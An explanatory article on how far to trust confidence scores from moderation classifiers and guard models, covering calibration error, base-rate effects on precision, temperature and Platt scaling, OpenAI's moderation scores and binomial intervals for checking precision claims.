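# How far to trust the confidence that classifiers report when they detect policy violations

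## What "99 percent confidence" in a detected violation can mean

Online platforms and AI developers use machine-learning classifiers to find violations, meaning content that breaks their written policies. A classifier may check a user's message, a picture, a chatbot's answer or the record of what an AI agent did on a computer. It labels the item a violation or allowed, and usually also returns a number between 0 and 1. Because policies differ, the same item can be a violation on one platform and allowed on another.

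Some of these classifiers are guard models, such as Llama Guard and WildGuard, which are trained specifically to sort content into allowed and violating. Others are LLM judges, which are general-purpose language models prompted to decide whether an item is a violation.

The sample input in OpenAI's *Moderations*, the reference page for a free service that developers use to screen text and images, is the message "I want to kill them." In a third-party copy of an earlier edition of the page, an older model scores this message 0.997 for violence, 0.57 for threatening harassment and 0.23 for hate, and flags it for the first two but not for hate. The message alone does not show whether the writer broke a rule, because they may be threatening classmates or complaining about aphids. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives the similar example of a user who wants to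 "kill" a computer process.

The 0.997 is a confidence score, the number that a classifier attaches to its verdict on one item. An operator sets a threshold and flags every item that scores above it. A higher threshold yields fewer false alarms but more missed violations. Users of a service do not always know the threshold. OpenAI's guide *Moderation* shows a frame from a war film that the model flags for violence at 0.86 but not for graphic violence at 0.38, without stating the threshold for either category. One contributor to the developer-forum thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values* asked OpenAI to return the threshold with each result, because developers otherwise have to guess it.

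Someone who reports "99 percent confidence" in a violation may be making any of several claims, and different evidence would refute each of them.

### The score and the probability

Literally, "99 percent confidence" means that the model returned a score of 0.99. In the 2026 tests in *Safety-Flag*, Hu had language models choose between option A (flag) and option B (do not flag), and the score was the probability that the model assigned to its chosen letter. Hu also asked each model to state its confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, which gave a second, different number for the same verdict. The claim that the score was 0.99 is false if the log of the run shows a different number, but a harmless message with that score does not refute it, because the claim concerns only the model's output.

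Little can therefore be concluded from a score of 99 percent. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a guard model that writes out its reasoning before the verdict, and found that 99.8 percent of its scores were at zero or one. A score near 1 from such a guard adds almost no information to the flag itself. Raw scores can also change meaning over time. OpenAI warns developers that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its service and that rules built on the scores may need recalibration. A newcomer can also mistake the score for a measure of severity. The developer who opened the forum thread wondered whether a 50 percent score for sexual content meant pornography or "a woman in a short skirt".

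A stronger claim is that the 0.99 is a probability. A classifier is calibrated when its confidence scores match observed frequencies, so that 99 percent of the items scored 0.99 are violations. To test this, an auditor can collect many items with scores near 0.99, have human reviewers judge each one without seeing the score, and count the violations. If only 80 in 100 are violations, the claim is false. A single harmless item doesn't disprove the claim, because about one in a hundred should be harmless even if it is true.

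OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) states that the new model's scores "more accurately represent the probability" that content violates the relevant policies. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the precision-recall curve for each category (0.875 for violence, 0.637 for threatening harassment). These figures cannot confirm the claim, because they measure only how well the scores rank violations above allowed items. If the scores were accurate probabilities and OpenAI halved them all, the ranking and the reported figures would not change, but an item with a 99 percent chance of being a violation would score about 0.5.

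In practice too, a classifier can rank cases well but be poorly calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest classifiers in its comparison but gave less reliable confidence estimates than another classifier. Across the language models that Hu tested, confidence averaged 94 percent and accuracy averaged 74 percent.

Researchers usually summarise miscalibration as the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort items into groups with similar confidence, take the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct verdicts, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

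ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of items in group b and N is the number of items overall. The average can hide a serious error among the highest scores. If 2 percent of items score 0.99 and only half of those are violations, the group's confidence is 49 percentage points too high, but this adds only about one point to the ECE. *Safety Reconstructed* therefore also counts the wrong verdicts that a guard gives with more than 90 percent confidence. Developers can correct poor scores after training, but they need a sample of items that human reviewers have already labelled.

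### Error rates when violations are rare

"99 percent" may also describe how a classifier performs over a whole collection of items. Four quantities matter here:

- Sensitivity, also known as recall, is the share of true violations that the classifier flags.
- Specificity is the share of allowed items that it leaves unflagged. The false-positive rate is 1 minus the specificity.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are true violations.
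- Prevalence is the share of all items that are true violations.

A classifier's high sensitivity means little if its specificity is low. One of Hu's models, Llama-3.1-8B, caught about 92 percent of harmful content but also flagged 85 percent of benign content, including a sentence in which someone described coming out to their parents as hard and freeing.

People often confuse precision with specificity, and the confusion matters most when violations are rare. For example, a platform might screen 1,000,000 items, of which 1 in 1,000 is a violation, using a classifier with 90 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity.

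| | Violations | Allowed items | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags 900 of the 1,000 violations. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 allowed items, or 1 percent. Precision is 900 divided by 10,890, or about 8 percent, so roughly eleven flags in twelve are false. An operator could still advertise this classifier as "99 percent accurate", since 98.99 percent of its classifications are correct. A program that never flagged anything would be correct on 99.9 percent of items.

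The general formula, which *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) applies to detectors of AI-generated images, is

precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where π is the prevalence, TPR the sensitivity and FPR the false-positive rate. With the error rates of the example held fixed, precision is 98.9 percent when half the items are violations, 91 percent when one in ten is, and 48 percent when one in a hundred is. A developer who tests on a balanced benchmark can thus truthfully report a precision of about 99 percent for a classifier whose flags will mostly be wrong on the platform. To reach 99 percent precision at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, with the same sensitivity, the classifier could afford only nine false flags among the 999,000 allowed items.

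*Fusion Under Component Failure* reports that low prevalence can reverse a choice between detectors. At a prevalence of 1 percent, one detector alone would have a precision of 57 percent. A combination of several detectors would have a precision of only 13 percent, because its false-positive rate is 9.4 times as high.

Judging a detector by its error rates while ignoring prevalence is known as the base-rate fallacy. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) traces the point to work by Bar-Hillel in 1980. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict misbehaviour by AI models before it happens, avoids the fallacy by computing precision at an assumed prevalence of 8 percent. It set a bar it considers lenient, with at most 25 percent of cases missed and at least 70 percent precision, and none of the models it evaluated achieved the balance between the two that it considers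 necessary for deployment. The 8 percent figure is a proxy taken from malicious user queries, and precision would be worse at a lower prevalence.

A claim of 99 percent precision therefore applies only to the flags from one stream of items. An auditor tests it by having reviewers check a random sample of those flags. The claim fails if clearly more than one in a hundred of the flagged items turns out to be allowed. Violations that the classifier missed don't affect it.

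Testing a claimed 1 percent false-positive rate requires a different sample, made up of items that reviewers have found to be allowed, whether or not the classifier flagged them. The claim fails if the classifier flags clearly more than one in a hundred of those items. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of this kind on five collections of mostly harmless material, including school mathematics and programming tasks. The guard model Llama-Guard-3-8B flagged an average of 0.06 percent of the queries and 0.07 percent of the responses. Nobody had fully audited the collections for unsafe items, so the true rates may be slightly lower. The material was also easy to classify. Even the more balanced of Hu's models raised more false alarms on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, than on ordinary toxic and non-toxic dialogue. A false-positive rate is therefore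 hard to interpret without a description of the allowed items it was measured on.

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) tested a guard model called LR-Guard on the WildJailbreak dataset and reported a precision of 99.03 percent, a recall of 96.70 percent and a false-positive rate of 9.05 percent. About 99 in 100 flags were correct, but the guard also flagged about one in eleven harmless prompts. By the formula above, both can be true only if about 90 percent of the test prompts were harmful. On a platform where 1 item in 1,000 is a violation, the same error rates would give a precision of about 1 percent. Actual precision would probably be higher, because the test uses harmless prompts that are easy to mistake for harmful ones (such as "How can I not bomb the test at school?"), and everyday messages should cause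 fewer false alarms. Still, the 99 percent figure depends heavily on the high share of harmful prompts in the test set.

### Intervals and single verdicts

Statisticians use "99 percent confidence" in yet another sense, to describe a confidence interval, which is a range computed from a sample. A platform might report, with 99 percent confidence, that between 0.08 and 0.12 percent of its items are violations. The 99 percent describes the method used to compute the range. If the platform drew many new samples and computed a range from each, about 99 in 100 of those ranges would contain the true rate.

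*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Pinterest, the image-sharing platform. Each day the system draws a random sample, weighted towards widely seen and risky content, and a language model labels the sampled items. The system then estimates the share of views that went to violating content, correcting for the weighting so that the estimate represents the whole platform. This prevalence counts views, whereas the definition above counts items, so a violation that nobody sees adds nothing to it. The reported 95 percent interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the typical size of the chance error from sampling. A 99 percent interval would use 2.58 instead of 1.96, so it would be wider and give the rate less precisely.

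A procedure that produces 99 percent confidence intervals should miss the true rate about once in a hundred times, so a single miss does not show that the 99 percent claim is false. A better test is to compute many intervals where the true rate is known, either in a simulation or in a collection that reviewers have labelled completely. If clearly more than one in a hundred of these intervals miss the true rate, the claim is false.

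A correctly calculated interval can also describe the wrong quantity. The classifier in the worked example flags 1.089 percent of items. If those million items are a random sample of the platform's content, a 99 percent interval for the share of flagged items runs from about 1.06 to 1.12 percent. The true share of violations is 0.1 percent, far outside that range, and a larger sample would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that, in general, the raw share of positive verdicts from an imperfect judge is a biased estimate of the true share. Dobi and colleagues calculate that at a prevalence of 0.1 percent, even a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent makes about half of all measured violations false. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that evaluators state which randomness an interval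 represents, such as the choice of test items, the choice of labelled items used to estimate the judge's errors, or variation between repeated runs.

A confidence interval describes a rate over many items, so it doesn't apply to the verdict on a single message such as "I want to kill them." That verdict is either right or wrong, and a reader can estimate the probability that it is right from what is known about the message. If the reader knows only that the message is one of the 10,890 flags in the worked example, that probability is about 8 percent. A high score may justify a higher figure, since flags that barely cleared the threshold are presumably wrong more often than flags near the top of the scale.

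Still, the 10,890 flags contain only 900 violations, so at most 909 of them can have a calibrated score of 0.99. If the classifier gives 0.99 to most of its flags, its scores are not calibrated for that platform, however well they matched the frequencies in the developer's own tests. Someone would at least have to rescale them to the platform's prevalence.

People who have to act on such figures can disagree about which ones to trust. Some may treat a properly calibrated score as the probability that the item is a violation. Others may trust only error rates measured against human labels. Advocates of distribution-free guarantees want limits on error that hold even if the model behind the scores is poor. The most sceptical would trust no score, error rate or guarantee on new material until someone has taken fresh measurements there.

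## The view that a calibrated score can be read as a probability

An operator who knows the probability that an item is a violation can decide what to do with it by comparing costs. Suppose a missed violation does ten times as much harm as a false alarm. If an item has probability p of being a violation, leaving it up causes a miss with probability p, and flagging it causes a false alarm with probability 1 − p. Flagging is cheaper whenever 10 × p exceeds 1 − p, which happens when p is above 1/11, or about 0.09. The general rule is

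threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

A platform that suspends accounts automatically might treat a false alarm as 99 times as bad as a miss, in which case it should suspend only when the score is above 0.99. A platform that sends flagged items to a reviewer could set a much lower threshold. Both can use the same classifier without retraining it.

Error rates don't give an operator this freedom. Precision is an average over all flags at one threshold, so it doesn't distinguish a flag that barely cleared the threshold from one that is nearly certain. An operator can also sum calibrated scores over a day's items to estimate how many violations there were.

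Calibrated scores should also make it easier to replace a model. If nine in ten items scored 0.9 are violations under both the old model and the new one, the operator can keep the old threshold. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, a note to developers from September 2024, gives this as the reason calibration is useful. The number of flags may still change, because a better model gives fewer items a middling score.

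All of this requires scores that match observed frequencies, and the scores that come straight out of a model seldom do.

### How a verdict becomes a number

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before writing each token, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1.

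To get a score from a guard model, a developer looks at the point where the model is about to write "safe" or "unsafe" and reads off the probabilities of those two tokens. Other tokens take up some of the probability, so the developer divides by the sum of the two, a step known as renormalising. If "unsafe" has a probability of 0.60 and "safe" 0.20, the score is 0.60 / 0.80, or 0.75. The result depends only on the difference z between the two logits:

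score = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = logit("unsafe") − logit("safe")

When z is zero the score is 0.5, and a positive z favours a flag. Hu computed scores this way for four guard models, and for general-purpose models using the option letters A and B. Hu then took the larger of the two probabilities as the confidence in the verdict, so the confidence never falls below 0.5. If an item has a 0.01 probability of "unsafe", for example, the verdict is that it is allowed, with a confidence of 0.99. Anyone who reads "0.99" in a log therefore needs to know whether the developer recorded the probability of "unsafe" or the confidence in the verdict.

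The score is the probability that the model will write a particular token, which can depend on things that have nothing to do with the item. Hu swapped the letters for "flag" and "do not flag" and reran four of the models on three sets of test items. Llama-3.1-8B's false-alarm rate fell from 97 to 33 percent on one set, from 100 to 42 percent on another and from 68 to 36 percent on the third. OLMo-2-7B's rose from 3 to 73 percent on a set of moral judgments. These scores evidently partly reflected a preference for one of the letters.

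An alternative to using token probabilities is to ask the model to state its confidence, and for some commercial models this is the only option. The interface to gpt-5.4-mini, for example, does not provide token probabilities, so Hu could record only its verdict and its stated confidence. A scale from 1 to 10 is too coarse to separate 95 percent from 99 percent. Even so, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probability for all six general-purpose models that Hu tested, with an ECE of 0.040 to 0.189 compared with 0.126 to 0.368. Token probability was better at identifying the verdicts most likely to be wrong. Hu also asked each model the same question five times and used the agreement among its answers as a score. For every model, this score was worse than token probability at identifying wrong verdicts.

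Some published scores were assigned by hand and can't be read as probabilities. *Trust The Typical* (2026) compared several safety classifiers using a measure that needs a continuous score, but some of the LLM judges in the comparison returned only a category. The paper therefore assigned 0.9 to a "safe" verdict and 0.1 or 0.05 to an unsafe one. This is a reasonable way to put verdicts in order, but the 0.9 doesn't mean that nine in ten such items are safe.

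### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

A reliability diagram shows how well a set of scores is calibrated. An auditor groups labelled items by confidence, as for the ECE, then plots the share of correct verdicts in each group against the group's average confidence. If the scores are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean the classifier is overconfident.

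The table gives an invented example with 1,000 items.

| Confidence | Items | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 700 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.18 |

With each gap weighted by the group's share of the items, the ECE is

0.1 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.18 = 0.161

The maximum calibration error is a stricter measure. It is the largest gap, which here is 0.18, and it suits uses where a large error in one group could do serious damage.

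The diagram and the ECE both depend on how the auditor groups the items. In a small sample, chance pushes each group off the diagonal, and these errors add up instead of cancelling because the formula uses the absolute value of each gap. Small samples therefore tend to overstate the ECE. Hu reduced this problem by pooling all test items, and checked that the models ranked in the same order whether the groups were of equal size or equal width.

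A low ECE doesn't make a classifier useful, because its scores also have to separate violations from allowed items. On a test set in which half the items are violations, a program that gives every item a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help distinguish the two.

### Why neural networks are overconfident

Neural networks are now known for overconfidence, but Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana showed in 2005 that they typically gave well-calibrated probabilities when choosing between two classes. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that this was no longer true of the larger networks then in use.

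"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" compared LeNet, an older five-layer network, with ResNet, a newer one with 110 layers, on small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. ResNet classified more photographs correctly, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 16.5 percent, compared with 4.9 percent for LeNet.

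Their explanation starts with how networks learn. Training usually minimises the negative log-likelihood, a penalty equal to −ln(q), where q is the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. The penalty is about 0.01 when q is 0.99 and about 0.001 when q is 0.999. Once a large network classifies nearly every training item correctly, it can still reduce the penalty by becoming more confident. It still makes mistakes on new items, and now makes many of them with high confidence.

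Guo and colleagues saw this happen during training. In one stretch, the network's error rate on test pictures fell from 29 to 27 percent while the penalty on the same pictures got worse, so the network was becoming more accurate but less calibrated. They also found that calibration worsened with more layers, wider layers, batch normalisation (a technique that stabilises training) and less weight decay (a restraint on the size of the network's internal weights). They did not claim to have proved that any of these was the cause.

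These were mostly image classifiers, with a few small text models, and none was a guard model or a modern language model. The work is evidence that training can make a network overconfident, but can't show how overconfident a particular moderation system is today.

### Rescaling the scores

Developers correct the raw scores with a formula fitted to a labelled sample that was not used to train the model.

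Platt scaling, which John Platt proposed in 1999, works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the labelled sample and record z, the difference between the logits, for every item.
2. Find the two numbers a and b for which σ(a × z + b) has the lowest average negative log-likelihood on the sample.
3. For each new item, report σ(a × z + b) as the score.

The number a stretches or shrinks the scores around the middle, while b moves them all towards "violation" or all towards "allowed".

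Temperature scaling divides z by a single number T, the temperature, and reports σ(z / T). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that for two classes this is Platt scaling with b set to zero. A temperature above 1 pulls all scores towards 0.5, and a temperature below 1 pushes them towards 0 or 1.

For example, a labelled sample might contain 100 items that all have a raw score of 0.99, of which only 80 are violations. A score of 0.99 corresponds to z = ln(0.99 / 0.01), or about 4.6. At this score the average penalty is 0.93, mostly because each of the 20 wrong verdicts has a penalty of 4.6. The average penalty is lowest, at 0.50, when the score equals the true share of 0.80, which corresponds to z = 1.39. The fitted temperature is therefore 4.6 / 1.39, or about 3.3.

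The next table applies the lowest and the highest temperature that Hu fitted to a language model, 2.7 and 9.0.

| Raw score | After T = 2.7 | After T = 9.0 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| 0.999 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| 0.999999 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

A raw score of 0.99 thus becomes about 0.85 for one model and 0.62 for the other. To reach 0.99 after rescaling, an item needs a raw score of about 0.999996 at the lower temperature, and one that differs from 1 only in the eighteenth decimal place at the higher temperature. Rounding the raw scores to two or three decimals therefore discards the information that the method needs.

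Histogram binning does without a formula for the shape of the error:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into groups, or bins.
2. In each bin, count what share of the labelled items are violations.
3. Give every new item whose raw score falls into the bin that share as its score.

If 200 labelled items score above 0.9 and 130 of them are violations, every later item in that bin gets a score of 0.65. The method can correct errors that differ from one part of the scale to another, but it erases all differences within a bin. A bin with few labelled items gives an unreliable score. The method can also reverse verdicts, for example when fewer than half of the items in a bin just above 0.5 are violations.

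In the tests by Guo and colleagues, temperature scaling, the simplest method, usually did best on images. It cut the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.5 to 1.3 percent, while histogram binning cut it to 2.7 percent. Matrix scaling, a version of Platt scaling with thousands of adjustable numbers, raised it to 25.5 percent because it fitted noise in the labelled sample. Temperature scaling did better than binning on some text collections and worse on others.

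Guo and colleagues assumed that the labelled sample and the later items come from the same distribution. A change in prevalence alone breaks this assumption. If half the items in the sample are violations, a correctly calibrated score of 0.99 means the odds of a violation are 99 to 1. On a platform where 1 item in 1,000 is a violation, the odds before seeing the score are 1 to 999 instead of 1 to 1, so the same score gives odds of 99 to 999, or a probability of 9 percent.

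In Platt scaling, this correction leaves a at 1 and sets b to −6.9. It is valid if the violations and the allowed items on the platform each resemble those in the sample, so that only their proportions differ. Temperature scaling can't make the correction because it has no b. A developer who fits a temperature on a balanced benchmark therefore gets scores calibrated for a platform where half of the items are violations.

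### Rescaling tested on content moderators

Hu's *Safety-Flag* (July 2026) tests these methods in detail on language models that moderate content. It uses 198 to 200 items from each of seven existing benchmarks, about half harmful and half benign. The benchmarks cover harmful question-and-answer pairs (BeaverTails), safe prompts that sound dangerous and their unsafe counterparts (XSTest), immoral actions (Ethics), adversarial prompts (WildGuard), a detailed list of safety categories (Aegis), offensive dialogue (ToxiChat) and statements about social groups (ToxiGen).

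Hu tested six general-purpose models and four guard models on these items, plus three others for reference. Qwen2.5-32B, one of the six, is not ranked because Hu ran it only once and with varying numerical precision. The average confidence of 94 percent and accuracy of 74 percent mentioned earlier are for the general-purpose models.

Hu split the pooled items at random into halves, fitted one temperature per model on one half, measured the ECE on the other, and repeated this 20 times. Hu also tested whether confidence can be used to identify which verdicts need a human check. The test assigns the half of the items with the lowest confidence to reviewers and measures the error rate on the half that remains automatic.

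| Model | ECE before | Temperature | ECE after | Error rate, all items automatic | Error rate on the more confident half |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.125 | 5.9 | 0.038 | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.169 | 6.2 | 0.037 | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.194 | 8.1 | 0.051 | 20.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.198 | 5.7 | 0.035 | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.125 | 2.7 | 0.048 | 32.2% | 24.7% |
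| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 | 9.0 | 0.118 | 46.4% | 33.2% |

All the temperatures are well above 1, so every model was overconfident. Fitting one temperature per model reduced the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. For five of the six models, the remaining error was around 0.05 or less. That is good enough for many decisions, but it doesn't establish whether scores near 0.99 are accurate.

Rescaling did not change which items the model flagged, because dividing z by a positive number can't change its sign. Rescaling also keeps the items in the same order, so the same ones go to the reviewers. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, flags 85 percent of benign items at any temperature. The last two columns of the table would be the same with raw or rescaled scores.

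Those columns also show that overconfidence and poor ranking are separate faults. Qwen2.5-7B needed one of the highest temperatures, yet sending its least confident half to reviewers left an error rate of 8.4 percent on the rest, down from 20.5 percent overall. OLMo-2-7B needed the lowest temperature and gained least from review. For Qwen2.5-32B, sending only the least confident fifth to reviewers left an error rate of 7.3 percent on the rest, just over half the overall rate. Llama-3.1-8B was wrong on a third of the verdicts in its most confident half.

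Calibration can also differ between harmful and benign items in ways that an overall average doesn't show. Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on benign ones. It nearly always answers "flag" with high confidence, which is right for the harmful half and wrong for most of the benign half. Some difference is unavoidable, since even a perfectly calibrated score of 0.9 is wrong for the tenth of items that are benign, but 0.730 is far larger than this would explain. An operator can't correct the two groups separately without knowing which items are harmful. The operator can see which items the model flagged, but judging by its error rates, only about 52 percent of its flags on this balanced set were correct.

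OLMo-2-7B has the opposite problem. It had the lowest ECE of the ranked models before rescaling, but it missed 54 percent of harmful items. Its ECE also varied from 0.039 on Aegis to 0.446 on BeaverTails, where it missed 94 percent of the harm. No single temperature can correct both, since one high enough for BeaverTails would make the Aegis scores too low. In Hu's test, a fitted temperature also held for other items from the same mixture of benchmarks, but an operator whose content has a different mixture would need to fit a new one.

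The four guard models had average ECEs of 0.076 to 0.178, lower than the general-purpose models' mean of 0.205. Two of them had trained on data that overlaps with the benchmarks, but the guards still averaged 0.13 without the overlapping cases. The guards also raised fewer false alarms, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5 percent of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2 percent. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so it may correctly give a low score to an item that breaks the benchmark's policy but not its own.

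Hu also asked which moderator would be cheapest at different levels of prevalence, using the formula

cost = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

where π is the prevalence and λ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. At equal costs, OLMo-2-7B is the cheapest when up to 10 percent of items are harmful, despite missing more than half of them, because it raises few false alarms. When half the items are harmful and a miss costs ten times as much, Gemma-2-9B is cheapest. This comparison takes each model's verdicts as fixed. With calibrated scores, an operator could instead choose the model that ranks items best and move its threshold as costs and prevalence change. Hu did not test that strategy, but it is what the argument for calibrated scores recommends, and the low ranking errors of Qwen2.5-32B suggest that it would often work better than switching models.

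### OpenAI's moderation scores

OpenAI has changed its position on whether developers may read its moderation scores as probabilities. An older edition of its guide, quoted by a participant in the forum thread *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, describes the scores as raw output that denotes the model's confidence and says they "should not be interpreted as probabilities." *Llama Guard* (2023), the paper that introduced the guard model of that name, used OpenAI's service for comparison and nevertheless stated that the service "returns the probability score per category".

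In September 2024 OpenAI announced that the scores of its new model were calibrated. A developer replied with the scores that the old and new models gave one item. The harassment score had risen from 0.46 to 0.89, and the graphic violence score had fallen from 0.46 to 0.18. With a threshold of 0.4 for graphic violence, the old model would have flagged the item and the new one would not. One item can't show which model was right, but this one shows why an operator would want scores that keep their meaning when the model changes, and that operators had to set new thresholds at least once to get such scores.

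The evidence OpenAI published with the announcement, and again in its developer sheet of June 2026, concerns ranking, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). To compute it, a tester lowers the threshold step by step from the top score, plots precision against recall at each step, and measures the area under the resulting curve.

Suppose a classifier scores five items, and the items ranked first, second and fourth by score are violations, while the other two are allowed. Precision is 1/1 when the threshold reaches the first violation, 2/2 at the second and 3/4 at the third, because one of the four flagged items is allowed. A common way to compute the area under the precision-recall curve is to average these three values, which gives 0.92 for any scores that produce this ranking.

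OpenAI's sheet gives AUPRC values from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, but no ECE or reliability diagram. The categories are also hard to compare, because a classifier that ranks items at random has an AUPRC equal to the prevalence of violations in the test set. A value of 0.637 is impressive only if violations are rare in the test set, and the sheet doesn't give their prevalence. The tests date from the release in September 2024 and don't cover newer datasets.

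The scores in OpenAI's own example are hard to reconcile with the idea that each is the probability that the item belongs to that category. In the note to developers, the text "I want to kill them!" with a picture of a crowd scores 0.63 for threatening harassment and 0.30 for harassment. OpenAI defines threatening harassment as harassment that also includes violence or serious harm, so it can't be more probable than harassment. Violent illicit content (0.24) likewise scores higher than illicit content (0.23).

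The labels may follow a different rule from the published definitions, for instance if reviewers put each item in only one of the two categories. Each score may also be calibrated on its own, so that 63 percent of all items scored 0.63 for threatening harassment are violations, and 30 percent of all items scored 0.30 for harassment are. But for the items that have both scores, at least one of the numbers must be wrong. Calibration is a property of a group of items, and a single item belongs to many groups with different violation rates.

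A developer in the thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values* reported an image that the service flagged for violence at a score of 0.35. If that score is a true probability, the image probably complies with the policy, and by the formula at the start of this section, flagging it makes sense only if a miss is almost twice as bad as a false alarm. OpenAI may weigh the two errors that way, but a developer who weighs them differently should choose another threshold.

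OpenAI's current guide no longer contains the old warning, but it doesn't call the scores probabilities. It again describes them as the model's confidence and advises developers to treat them as signals for their own policy, "not as an automatic blocking decision". It also warns that rules based on the scores may need recalibration after an upgrade, which weakens the 2024 promise that thresholds would carry over. Both statements can be true if each new model is only approximately calibrated, but then operators have to check their thresholds after every upgrade, which calibration was supposed to make unnecessary.

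Even a perfectly calibrated score would give the probability that content matches OpenAI's category, which may not be what an operator wants to know. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) used the self-harm scores to sort posts by suicide risk, from indicator through ideation and behaviour to attempt, with cut-offs set by eye at 0.10, 0.35 and 0.70. The scores for ideation and behaviour overlapped so much that no fixed threshold cleanly separated adjacent levels. A post that certainly concerns self-harm can still describe a low risk. Likewise, a film site that allows war scenes can't read a violence score of 0.86 as an 86 percent chance that a picture breaks its rules. To get that probability, the site would have to label a sample of its own items under those rules and fit the Platt scaling parameters a and b to that sample.

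## The view that only measured error rates count, and how many checked flags a 99 percent claim needs

Every calibrated score is based on a count of labelled items. Without those labels, a score only ranks items. People who trust only measured error rates therefore argue that an operator should report the count itself. If a platform claims that 99 percent of its flags are correct, its reviewers should check a sample of flags and publish how many were correct.

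Counting errors also works when a classifier returns only a verdict, with no score to calibrate. The count covers the whole system, including the threshold and any filters around the model, and requires no assumption about how errors vary with the score. The drawback is that a 99 percent claim needs more labels than most people would guess.

### Intervals for precision

If reviewers check 100 randomly chosen flags and find one wrong, the observed precision is 99 percent, but another 100 flags might have contained no errors, or four. A confidence interval gives the range of true precision values compatible with the sample.

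Textbooks usually teach the Wald interval, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed precision, n is the number of flags checked, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. With one error in 100 flags, it runs from 97.0 to 101.0 percent, though precision can't exceed 100 percent. With no errors, it shrinks to the single value 100 percent, but 100 correct flags don't prove that the classifier is perfect. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, call the interval's coverage (the share of samples for which it contains the true value) chaotic, and warn that the usual textbook rules for when it is safe to use are misleading.

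McGrath and Burke (2021) give an extreme case in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*. For an expected error rate of 1 percent and a margin of 4 percentage points, the standard formula gives a sample size of 24. The resulting "95 percent" interval contains the true rate only 21 percent of the time, because most samples of 24 contain no errors.

The Clopper-Pearson interval avoids this by working directly with the probabilities of each possible count. If x of the n flags are correct, the lower limit L is the precision at which a sample would have a 2.5 percent chance of containing x or more correct flags. The upper limit U is the precision at which it would have a 2.5 percent chance of containing x or fewer. In formulas,

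L = Beta(α/2; x, n − x + 1)

U = Beta(1 − α/2; x + 1, n − x)

where α is 0.05 for 95 percent confidence, and Beta(q; a, b) is the value below which a share q of the beta distribution with parameters a and b lies. Spreadsheets have a built-in function for it. When all n flags are correct, U is simply 1.

For 99 correct flags in 100, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 94.6 to 99.97 percent. The upper limit, U, is the accuracy at which the chance of getting 99 or fewer correct is 2.5 percent. That is the chance that not all 100 are correct, so 1 − U^100 = 0.025 and U = 0.9997. *Binomial Distribution* (Collins, 2010), a US Army report on testing equipment that either works or fails, includes the lower limit in its tables. The sample is thus compatible with an error rate of 5.4 percent, more than five times the observed 1 percent.

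The Wilson interval needs only ordinary arithmetic:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For the same sample, the Wilson interval runs from 94.6 to 99.8 percent. The NIST handbook page *Confidence intervals* recommends it for nearly all sample sizes and proportions, and adds the exact binomial method, known as the Clopper-Pearson interval, for very small samples or very few failures. The Clopper-Pearson interval covers the true value in at least 95 percent of samples, and often more, so it is wider. McGrath and Burke calculate that it needs about 40 percent more items for the same relative margin of error. Because the Wilson interval's coverage can fall slightly short of 95 percent, an auditor who wants that coverage guaranteed should use the Clopper-Pearson interval and accept the extra width.

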